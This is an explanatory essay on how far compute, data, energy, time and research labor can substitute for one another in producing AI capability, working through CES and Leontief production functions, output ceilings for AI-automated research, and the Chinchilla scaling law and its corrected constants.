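# How far compute, data, energy, time and research labor can replace one another in producing AI capability

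## The inputs to AI and what it means for one to replace another

Developers of large AI models combine computing power, data, electricity, calendar time and the work of researchers. They seldom get more of all these inputs at once, so it matters whether a plentiful one can make up for a scarce one. Economists call this substitution and have had tools for studying it since the 1930s.

One laboratory might have twice the chips it had last year but no new text to train on. Another might have a million AI systems, each as good as a human researcher, but no new chips for their experiments. If the inputs replace one another easily, the first laboratory trains a much better model and the second does research enormously faster. If each input is useful only alongside the other, both laboratories gain little, and the next batch of chips or researchers adds even less.

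### What goes in and what comes out

"Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out, and it has three uses. Training compute goes into the runs that produce released models, research compute goes into experiments, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or the laboratory's own staff. A claim that "compute is the bottleneck" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which use is meant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems taking over research from people, covers only the replacement of human by AI labor and leaves a full account of compute's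 roles to later work.

Data means the text, images and practice tasks a model learns from. Energy powers the chips. Time matters because a fixed stock of chips performs more operations in six months than in three. Research labor is the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do in AI research.

These inputs produce two different outputs. One is the capability of a single trained model, which depends on training compute, data and the quality of the algorithms. The other is the speed at which the algorithms improve, which depends on research labor, research compute and the inference compute that runs AI assistants. A shortage of text therefore directly affects the model's capability, while a shortage of experiments directly affects how fast algorithms improve. New chips can ease either shortage, but each chip can be used for only one of these purposes at a time.

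Algorithmic efficiency, written A, links the two outputs. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so if the same result takes a third of the compute, A has tripled. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Multiplying A by training compute T gives effective compute, A × T. By this measure, tripling A on the same chips gives a laboratory the same model as tripling its chips would have with the old algorithms. This holds only if better algorithms help equally at every scale, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the gain from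 better algorithms may therefore arrive only if training compute keeps growing.

Algorithmic efficiency also explains how a laboratory could have a million AI researchers and no new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research labor as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute it takes to run one AI system that does a researcher's job. If the existing chips can run 100,000 such systems, a tenfold rise in A makes it a million. AI research labor, in other words, is itself made out of compute, and a laboratory can also get more of it by taking chips away from its customers or its experiments.

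### Moving along an isoquant

A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. Output elasticity expresses the same idea in percentages. If 1 percent more compute yields 0.3 percent more output, the output elasticity of compute is 0.3.

An isoquant is the set of input combinations that give the same output. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory's research progress is 2KL/(K + L), where K is units of research compute and L is the number of researchers. Each row below gives 100 units of progress.

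| Researchers (L) | Research compute (K) | Compute per researcher (K/L) | Marginal product of a researcher, relative to that of a unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 150 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 | 300 | 5 | 25 |

The laboratory needs 50 extra units of compute to make up for losing its first 25 researchers, and another 150 to make up for losing the next 15. The fewer researchers remain, the more compute it takes to replace each one, and the last column shows how fast that amount rises.

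The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), compares the last two columns. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs, along an isoquant, when the ratio of their marginal products changes by one percent:

σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(MPL/MPK)

where MPL and MPK are the marginal products of labor and compute. Between the first row and the second, K/L doubles while the ratio of marginal products quadruples, so σ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. Between the first and the third it is ln 5 / ln 25, again 0.5. This formula belongs to the family with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), for which σ is the same at every input ratio.

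The British economist John Hicks introduced the concept in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (Hicks, 1932). He wanted to know whether economic growth raises or lowers labor's share of national income, which required a measure of how easily one input replaces another. As HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* recounts, Joan Robinson introduced the same measure independently in 1933, and Abba Lerner soon pointed out that it describes the curvature of the isoquant. When σ is zero, the isoquant is a right angle because the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and adding more of only one doesn't raise output. When σ is infinite, the isoquant is a straight line, and a unit of one input replaces the same amount of the other however scarce the other becomes.

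Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. As an input becomes more plentiful, its output elasticity falls if σ is below 1, rises if σ is above 1, and stays constant if σ is exactly 1. Stern (2008) notes in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* that neither input is essential when σ is above 1, so enough of one could replace the other altogether. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of one input caps output, however much of the other is added.

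"Complement" and "substitute" have more than one meaning. Whitfill and Wu, like many economists, call inputs "gross complements" when σ is below 1 and "gross substitutes" when it is above 1, whereas Stern uses "gross" for elasticities that let the quantity of output change. In everyday speech, two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful. That is a much weaker condition, and with two inputs and constant returns to scale it holds at every finite σ. So extra researchers can make each chip more valuable and still be substitutes for chips in the sense that matters here.

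The meaning of σ depends on how much adjustment one allows. Hicks listed three ways an economy uses more of an input that has become cheaper: it makes more of the products that use a lot of the input, it adopts known methods that were not profitable before, and it searches for new methods. The third is invention, and he thought an analysis of substitution could not really leave it out. An AI laboratory that suddenly has many more chips has the same options. Next month it can only run its current methods at a larger scale, but within two years it may find methods that need far less of whichever inputs are scarce. We should expect σ to be higher over the longer period, so an estimate from one period may not hold for another.

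Because AI has more than two inputs, the elasticity between compute and labor also depends on what happens to the others, such as data. One definition of this elasticity holds the other inputs fixed, and another lets the firm readjust all of them after a price change. HET Website points out that the same pair of inputs can be complements under one common definition and substitutes under another. Stern calculated ten versions for a single classic dataset, found that they differ considerably, and concluded that no one of them is the true elasticity. Most work on AI avoids the problem by looking at two inputs at a time, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that the other inputs are held fixed.

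### Substitution and returns to scale

Substitution concerns the proportions of the inputs rather than their total amount, which is the subject of returns to scale. Hicks set economies of size aside before defining his elasticity. A process has constant returns to scale if doubling every input doubles output, but doubling only one input can still raise output very little. In the invented laboratory, 100 researchers with 1,000 units of compute make about 182 units of progress. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling only the compute raises it to about 190, a gain of less than 5 percent.

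AI research probably does not have constant returns overall, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Whitfill and Wu keep this apart from substitution by writing the rate at which algorithms improve as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here F combines research compute and labor with constant returns, and σ is a property of F alone. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 0.5, doubling both inputs raises the rate by only 41 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the same parameter under the name "stepping on toes". The exponent φ (phi) describes whether past progress makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and θ (theta) is a constant.

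The separation matters because either a shortage of compute or duplicated work can limit the gains from hiring. With the invented formula (σ = 0.5) and no parallel penalty, doubling the number of researchers from 100 to 200 while compute stays at 100 units raises the rate of improvement by 33 percent. If the two inputs are instead perfect substitutes, unit for unit, but λ is 0.5, the rate rises by only 22 percent. Someone who saw only the second result might blame a shortage of compute, when the cause is duplicated work.

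Cunningham and colleagues propose an inexpensive way to tell these apart, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer for both together measures returns to scale, and comparing it with the other two gives a rough estimate of σ. If the two inputs are equal in amount and importance, and returns to scale are constant, doubling one adds nothing when they work only in fixed proportions, 33 percent when σ = 0.5, 41 percent when σ = 1, and 50 percent when they are perfect substitutes. A manager's guess would have to be very accurate to distinguish the last three cases. The differences become very large only when one input grows a hundredfold or more, which no manager has experienced.

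### Why spending reveals output elasticity

Nobody outside the laboratories can observe marginal products, and the laboratories may not know them well either. Spending is easier to find out, and under two conditions an input's share of total spending equals its output elasticity. Much of the empirical work on AI research relies on this equality.

The first condition is that the firm minimizes its costs. It then adjusts its mix until the last dollar buys the same extra output whichever input it goes to. If a dollar of chips bought more progress than a dollar of salaries, the firm could shift money to chips and get the same progress for less. Prices therefore end up proportional to marginal products: pᵢ = μ × MPᵢ for every input i, with the same multiplier μ (mu) throughout. Multiply both sides by the quantity Xᵢ to get spending on the input, and divide by total spending. The multiplier cancels:

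share of input i = MPᵢXᵢ / (sum of MPⱼXⱼ over all inputs j)

Under the second condition, constant returns to scale, the sum in the denominator equals output Y by Euler's theorem. The fraction is then MPᵢXᵢ/Y, which is the definition of output elasticity.

The second row of the table can serve as a check. Suppose a researcher costs $400,000 a year and a unit of compute costs $100,000. The second row's mix of 75 researchers and 150 units then costs $45 million, against $50 million for the first row's and $54 million for the third's, so the laboratory chooses the second. Salaries make up $30 million of that, or two thirds, which matches the roughly two thirds of a percent more progress that 1 percent more researchers yields.

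Both conditions can fail. In *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017) study American manufacturing plants and expect the equality to hold at least on average across plants and in the long run. That doesn't mean it holds at one firm in one year. A laboratory still waiting for chips it has ordered, for example, doesn't yet have its preferred mix of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues accept that firms may not optimize, in which case they take the shares to show only what the firm believes about its marginal products. Returns to scale are less of a concern. Foster and colleagues find mildly increasing returns in the average industry, which would make each output elasticity somewhat larger than the spending share, by the same factor for every input. In the research equation above, λ captures any departure from constant returns, and F has constant returns by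 construction.

A more serious limit is that the rule holds only for small changes. If a laboratory devotes a third of its spending to compute, the rule implies that 3 percent more compute will produce roughly 1 percent more progress. It cannot predict the effect of a thousandfold increase, because the elasticity changes along the way. In the table, compute's output elasticity falls from one half in the first row to one third in the second and one sixth in the third. This follows Hicks's result that a more plentiful input takes a larger share of income only if σ is above 1. Two laboratories could have identical budgets today even if σ were 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, and a single year's accounts would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how the mix of chips and researchers shifts as their relative price changes.

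## CES and Leontief production functions and the ceiling set by a fixed input

The invented laboratory's formula, 2KL/(K + L), is one member of the CES family, which has the general form

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and K and L are any two inputs. The share parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of K. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. With a = 1/2 and ρ = −1, the formula turns back into 2KL/(K + L). In most examples here, K is research compute and L is research labor, but the algebra is the same for any other pair.

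Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function to economics in 1961, in "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), a history based partly on archives, treats it as a discovery that several economists made at about the same time. Two older functions set the elasticity of substitution, σ, in advance. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function, from the 1920s, and 0 in the fixed-proportions function named after Wassily Leontief. The CES function includes both and leaves σ to be estimated.

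### The elasticity and its special cases

The marginal products of the CES function are

MPK = a(Y/K)^(1−ρ) and MPL = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−ρ)

Dividing the marginal product of labor by that of capital gives MPL/MPK = [(1 − a)/a] × (K/L)^(1−ρ). If K/L rises by 1 percent, this ratio rises by 1 − ρ percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in K/L divided by the percentage change in MPL/MPK, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ) at any input ratio. σ is below 1 when ρ is negative and above 1 when ρ is positive.

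At ρ = 1 the formula becomes aK + (1 − a)L, the case of perfect substitutes.

The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a). For ρ close to zero, K^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln K, and L^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln L. The bracket is then approximately 1 + ρ[a ln K + (1 − a) ln L], and its logarithm divided by ρ is approximately a ln K + (1 − a) ln L, which is the logarithm of K^a × L^(1−a).

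As ρ goes to minus infinity, only the scarcer input counts. Suppose K is smaller than L, and take K out of the bracket:

Y = K × [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because L/K is above 1, (L/K)^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves K × a^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ also goes to zero, a^(1/ρ) goes to 1, and output equals K. In general, output is the smaller of K and L, which is the Leontief function. Actual requirements are rarely one to one, so economists usually divide each input by the amount needed per unit of output. If an experiment takes 64 chips and one researcher, a laboratory with 640 chips and 25 researchers can run ten experiments at a time, leaving 15 researchers idle.

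### Deriving the ceiling

When K and L both equal 1, Y also equals 1, whatever a and ρ are. It is convenient to start there and measure everything in multiples of today's amounts. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow:

Y = [a + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ and the second term shrink toward zero as L grows, so output approaches but never exceeds a ceiling of a^(1/ρ), or (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)) in terms of σ. If ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit and there is no ceiling. Cobb–Douglas has no ceiling either, because output is L^(1−a), which also grows without limit, though each further unit of L adds less than the one before.

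The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of starting output.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling if a = 1/3 | Ceiling if a = 1/2 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1,516 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 58 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains most of the figures for a = 1/2. It is a rough research note on whether AI systems that improve algorithms could set off accelerating progress without new hardware. In the note, output is the speed at which algorithms improve, so a ceiling of 32 means progress at most 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become. The values of ρ that are plausible for AI research are in dispute.

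The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. With a = 1/2, it is 51 at σ = 0.85, 512 at σ = 0.90 and about 524,000 at σ = 0.95. An estimate of 0.90 ± 0.05, which would be precise enough for most purposes in economics, is therefore consistent with unlimited labor speeding up research by anywhere from about fifty times to about half a million times.

The share parameter a matters almost as much. At ρ = −0.2, raising a from 1/3 to 2/3 lowers the ceiling from 243 to 7.6. At the starting point, a is the output elasticity of K, so when a is high, output responds mostly to K and adding L raises it less.

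The earlier isoquant table shows the same thing within a single formula. Compute's output elasticity falls from one half to one third to one sixth over the table's three rows, so at ρ = −1 the ceilings are 2, 3 and 6 times the current output of 100. The formula 2KL/(K + L) confirms this, since it approaches 2K as L grows, and 2K is 200, 300 and 600 in the three rows. A laboratory with a lot of compute per researcher has more to gain from extra researchers than one with little.

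Setting a = 1/2 is an assumption about where the laboratory starts, which Forethought makes for simplicity. One could replace 1/2 with compute's share of actual research spending if the two conditions that link spending to output elasticity hold.

### How slowly output approaches the ceiling

Knowing that output has a ceiling is not enough to know how soon the ceiling matters. The next table shows output as L grows, with K fixed at 1 and a = 1/2.

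| Labor, as a multiple of the start | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = −0.2 | Output with Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | Output at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 23.6 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At ρ = −1, nine times the labor brings output to 90 percent of the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, reaching half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times the labor, and reaching 90 percent takes about 230 million times. A laboratory could therefore keep raising output by adding labor for a very long time, though each tenfold increase would raise it by a smaller percentage than the last.

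Early in that range, it would be hard to tell whether output had a ceiling. Doubling labor raises output by 40 percent at ρ = −0.2 and by 41 percent with Cobb–Douglas. Forethought argues that the difference between the two stays minor when labor grows ten- to a thousandfold and becomes large from about a hundred-thousandfold. But the difference already seems more than minor at a thousandfold, where Cobb–Douglas gives three times as much output, so a project that takes one year with Cobb–Douglas takes three at ρ = −0.2. At a hundred-thousandfold, Cobb–Douglas gives 16 times as much output.

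### What happens to marginal products

As labor grows with compute fixed, each additional unit of labor adds less output, approaching zero, while an additional unit of compute would add more. At ρ = −0.2 and a = 1/2, one more unit of either input initially adds 0.5 units of output. With a thousand times the labor, one more unit of labor adds only 0.002, while one more unit of compute adds 8.3, about 4,000 times as much.

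When the laboratory has reached 10.4 times its original output, doubling labor again would raise output by 14 percent, while doubling compute would raise it by 73 percent. A laboratory that wants more output at that point has reason to look for compute, whether by buying chips, moving them from other uses or finding methods that need fewer of them. The ceiling, K × a^(1/ρ), rises in proportion to compute, so doubling compute nearly doubles output when output is close to the ceiling.

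Labor's marginal product can fall even when output has no ceiling. With Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling, a thousandfold increase in labor cuts it from 0.5 to 0.016. The two cases differ in their output elasticities. With Cobb–Douglas, 1 percent more labor always yields 0.5 percent more output. At ρ = −0.2, it yields 0.39 percent more once labor has grown tenfold, 0.20 percent after a thousandfold increase and 0.06 percent after a millionfold one. If input prices followed marginal products, compute would take 94 percent of the research budget after the millionfold increase. A steady rise in compute's share of spending while labor becomes more plentiful would therefore be evidence for σ below 1.

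### More than two inputs

The formula extends to any number of inputs if each has its own share and the shares add up to one:

Y = [a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The ceiling depends on how many inputs stay fixed. With five inputs, equal shares and ρ = −0.2, output can rise 3,125-fold if four inputs grow without limit and one stays fixed. If only one grows, the fixed inputs' shares add up to 0.8 and output can only roughly triple. Calculations that include only labor and compute miss this effect because they treat all other inputs as either irrelevant or growing in step.

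The extended formula also assumes that σ is the same for every pair of inputs, which is hard to believe for AI. Chips and the electricity that powers them are used in nearly fixed proportions, while a human programmer and an AI system that writes code may do the same job. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, points out that n inputs have n(n − 1)/2 elasticities, and that it is hard to define them so that they capture what the single σ does for two inputs. Compute, data, energy, time and research labor make ten pairs. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1962 that if the elasticities are all constant, they must also be equal to one another, apart from special cases in which some of them equal one.

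The usual way round this is a nested CES function, which combines the inputs in stages. For example, let human labor H and AI labor M first combine into total research labor X, and let X then combine with research compute K:

X = [bH^s + (1 − b)M^s]^(1/s)

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent s governs substitution between people and AI systems, and b is the share of human labor. Whitfill and Wu's equation for research labor adds AI labor to human labor, which corresponds to s = 1. AI labor can then grow without more people, and research compute alone sets the ceiling.

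Now suppose some of the work still requires people, so that s = −1 and b = 1/2, with ρ = −0.2 and a = 1/2 as before. If human labor is fixed, an unlimited supply of AI systems can only double X, which raises output by 40 percent. Human labor therefore limits output far more than research compute, which alone would have allowed a 32-fold increase.

In this example, the elasticity of substitution σ between AI labor and compute depends on s, ρ and the amount of human labor, and it changes as AI labor grows. The order of the stages is also an assumption. Someone who thinks AI systems could predict experimental results well enough to skip most experiments might combine AI labor with compute first and add human labor afterwards. The same shortage of chips would then do much less harm.

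### Why substitution is easier in the long run

Hicks counted the search for new methods as part of substitution. Jones (2003) models that search in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, a draft that led to his 2005 article "The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change".

Jones noted that American income per person had grown at a steady average rate for 125 years while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. In standard growth theory, the two can go together only if the production function is Cobb–Douglas, which implies that σ between capital and labor is 1 and that capital's share of income stays constant. Yet most estimates put σ below 1, although Jones found no individual study especially compelling. Capital's share also had a significant trend of at least a tenth of a percentage point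 a year in 22 of the 35 American industries he examined. He proposed that σ is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run. Estimates of σ and movements in income shares reflect the short run, while steady growth over a century depends on the long run.

In his model, a production technique is a recipe that works well only at one ratio of capital to labor. For a recipe with strictly fixed proportions,

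Y = min(uK, vL)

where u is the output it allows per unit of capital and v the output it allows per worker. Adding capital to a given recipe soon does nothing. With much more capital per worker, a firm needs a different recipe, and research consists of finding new ones. The long-run production function is the envelope of all known recipes, meaning the most that the best of them can produce at each input ratio.

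The shape of the envelope depends on how hard good recipes are to find. Jones assumed that each newly discovered recipe has a random u and a random v, drawn independently from Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, doubling the value one asks for always cuts the chance of finding it by the same factor. Let the chance that v exceeds some value y be proportional to y^(−p), and let the same hold for u with the exponent q. With k units of capital per worker, a recipe yields at least y per worker only if v is at least y and u is at least y/k. Because the draws are independent, the chances multiply:

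chance of a recipe that yields y or more ∝ y^(−p) × (y/k)^(−q) = k^q × y^(−(p+q))

Among N known recipes, the best one yields roughly the y at which the expected number of recipes that good falls to one. Solving for y gives

y ∝ N^(1/(p+q)) × k^(q/(p+q))

This is a Cobb–Douglas function in which capital's output elasticity is q/(p + q). An economy that can choose among enough recipes has σ = 1, even though each recipe has σ = 0.

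Jones checked the result by simulation. With 300 random recipes, p = 4 and q = 2, the predicted output elasticity is one third, and he measured 0.336. In a longer simulation, he drew nearly a million recipes over 100 periods and gave each a little flexibility (ρ = −1). The economy used one recipe for a while, and capital's share of income gradually fell. When the economy switched to another recipe, the share rose sharply again. Someone who observed only the period between two switches would have measured σ = 0.5.

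The difference could be large for a laboratory that suddenly has a thousand times as much research labor. With ρ = −1 and a = 1/2, the extra labor would at most double output under the laboratory's current methods. If the laboratory then found methods suited to the new ratio of inputs and the envelope was Cobb–Douglas, output would be about 32 times the starting level. Forethought uses Jones's argument in this way and adds that very fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research within days or weeks. The short run would then be so brief that ρ would in effect be close to zero.

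The long-run value of exactly 1 depends on the assumptions about the random draws. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, lets u and v depend on each other and obtains a wider family of long-run functions that includes both CES and Cobb–Douglas. Jones found another explanation of the gap between short and long run equally acceptable, in which a firm can choose any ratio of workers to machines when it orders the machines but cannot change it afterwards. That makes σ higher in the long run without making it equal to 1.

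Also, when K is fixed, a finite list of recipes always puts a ceiling on output. No recipe produces more than uK, so output can't exceed K times the highest u found so far. New discoveries raise the ceiling, but slowly. If q = 2, finding a recipe with ten times the previous record for u takes about a hundred times as many draws. If there is a physical limit to how much one can learn from a given amount of computation, u has a maximum and output has a permanent ceiling.

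The speed of the search is the weakest part of the analogy with AI research. In Jones's simulation, the number of known recipes grows at a fixed rate, and finding them takes no resources. An AI laboratory usually has to run experiments to learn whether a new way of doing research works, and those experiments use compute. If most of the search works this way, the shortage of chips would also slow a million fast AI researchers' search for ways to do without them, and the short run could last much longer than a few weeks. If they can do most of the search by reasoning, or with very small experiments, Forethought's shorter estimate is more plausible.

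## Training compute and data

Researchers have measured the production function for model size and training text directly, by training hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The formula that fits the results is close to a CES function with σ around 0.75. Extra compute can make up for a modest shortage of text, but the compute needed rises steeply as the shortage grows, and below a certain amount of text no amount of compute is enough.

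That limit applies when a model sees each piece of text once. Developers can also repeat text, generate it with other models, or have a model practice on tasks that a computer can grade. These methods save a good deal of text, but a shortage of something else eventually limits each one.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training text ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They fitted the results with

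L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Their sum, L − E, is the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

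Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With compute fixed, 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the second term by α percent, and the lost tokens raise the third by β percent. The best split therefore satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are close, model size and the amount of text should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. Earlier work had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

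Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this guidance is robust to perturbations of the original analysis.

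### The elasticity between parameters and tokens

If α and β are equal, one can define output as

Y = (L − E)^(−1/α) = [A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with ρ = −α, so σ = 1/(1 + α). Y rises as the loss falls, and it doubles when N and D both double. Measuring output by Y instead of the loss doesn't change σ, because combinations of N and D that give the same loss also give the same Y.

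If the exponents differ, σ varies along the isoquant. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the general expression. With u for A/N^α and v for B/D^β, it is

σ = (αu + βv) / [α(1 + β)u + β(1 + α)v]

At the compute-optimal point, αu equals βv and the expression reduces to σ = 2/(2 + α + β). The published exponents give σ = 0.76, which Hao and Merrill also report. σ changes little away from the optimum because it must lie between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), which are 0.75 and 0.78 here.

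A σ of 0.76 limits how much Y can rise when parameters increase but the text stays the same. With both exponents at 0.31 and a compute-optimal starting point, the share parameter is one half, and an infinitely large model trained on the same text raises Y at most 9.4-fold. Increasing both parameters and text 9.4-fold would produce the same gain and take just under 90 times the compute. This gain halves the reducible part of the loss.

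The value of σ differs between sets of training runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla law is wrong to simply add the two penalties. They raise the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The power leaves the isoquants' formula unchanged, so σ is still 2/(2 + α + β), but it changes the best-fitting exponents. They imply σ of about 0.74 on a set of 404 runs called Farseer, against 0.80 for the additive law, and 0.60 on the paper's own 134 runs, against 0.75. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the additive law does about as well as the paper's law. All of these values are below 1, so the complementarity seems solid, though the exact figure depends on the data and the model design. The paper's other finding, which matters more here, is that the additive law's errors are largest where model size and text are most out of proportion.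 A developer who replaces text with compute ends up in that region.

### What it costs to halve the data

Substituting compute for text differs slightly from substituting parameters for text, because processing the text also uses compute. At the compute-optimal point, extra text does not help unless compute also grows, because the developer would have to shrink the model to process it. A developer can therefore make up for a small loss of text with almost no extra compute. The extra compute needed rises at an increasing rate as more text is lost. For any dataset smaller than the compute-optimal one, the σ between compute and text is below 1/(1 + α), or about 0.75.

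Suppose Chinchilla's developers had had only half of its 1.4 trillion training tokens and wanted the same loss. The law's third term, which depends on data, would have been larger, so the second term, which depends on parameters, would have had to shrink by the same amount. With the published constants, that would have required 345 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Compute would have risen by a factor of about 2.5, since the model would have been about five times as large but trained on half as many tokens. With a quarter of the tokens, they would have needed over 150 trillion parameters and about 550 times the original compute. With an eighth, no model would have been large enough, because the third term alone would have exceeded the original model's entire reducible loss.

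These figures depend heavily on the constants, and the published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 used for Chinchilla. The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658) agree with the 20 and put σ at 0.74.

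The next table gives the compute needed to match Chinchilla's predicted loss with less text, as a multiple of the original compute.

| Constants | Half the text | A quarter of the text | Least text that could ever be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 2.5 | about 550 | 320 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.9 | 33 | 270 billion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.2 | 3.7 | 188 billion tokens |

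σ barely changes from the first row to the last, yet the cost of getting by on a quarter of the text falls by a factor of about 150. The main reason is the starting point. According to the published constants, Chinchilla already had too little text for its size, so taking away more was expensive. According to the corrected ones it was almost exactly compute-optimal. An eighth of the text, 175 billion tokens, is still too little in the last row, but only just, and a slightly different fit could reverse that.

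I would trust the 1.2 more than the 3.7.

The second figure is for a model with about a trillion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, or about a third of a token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula could not fit them, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the larger models among these had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar compute, for unknown reasons. Training on a quarter of the text may therefore take well over 3.7 times the compute.

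With the same constants, halving the reducible loss from a compute-optimal start takes about 49 times the compute if the amount of text can grow sevenfold. If the amount of text stays fixed, the same reduction takes on the order of 40,000 times the compute, and with the published constants it is impossible.

### What a Leontief approximation loses

Having calculated σ as 0.76, Hao and Merrill replace the Chinchilla law with a Leontief function, in which σ is zero:

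q = min(a × N^α, b × D^β)

Here q is the quality of the model, and a and b are how efficiently training uses parameters and text. They use it to work out how much a profit-maximizing firm should spend on training, and they justify it by arguing that parameters and text are approximately complements. The simplification makes their problem tractable, but the elasticity of substitution is 0.76, well above the Leontief value of zero. With both exponents at 0.31, doubling only the parameters from a compute-optimal start lowers the reducible loss by 9.7 percent, and doubling both inputs lowers it by 19.3 percent. Doubling the parameters alone would lower it by 10.2 percent under a Cobb–Douglas function and not at all under a Leontief function, so the Chinchilla law is nearly Cobb–Douglas for changes of this size.

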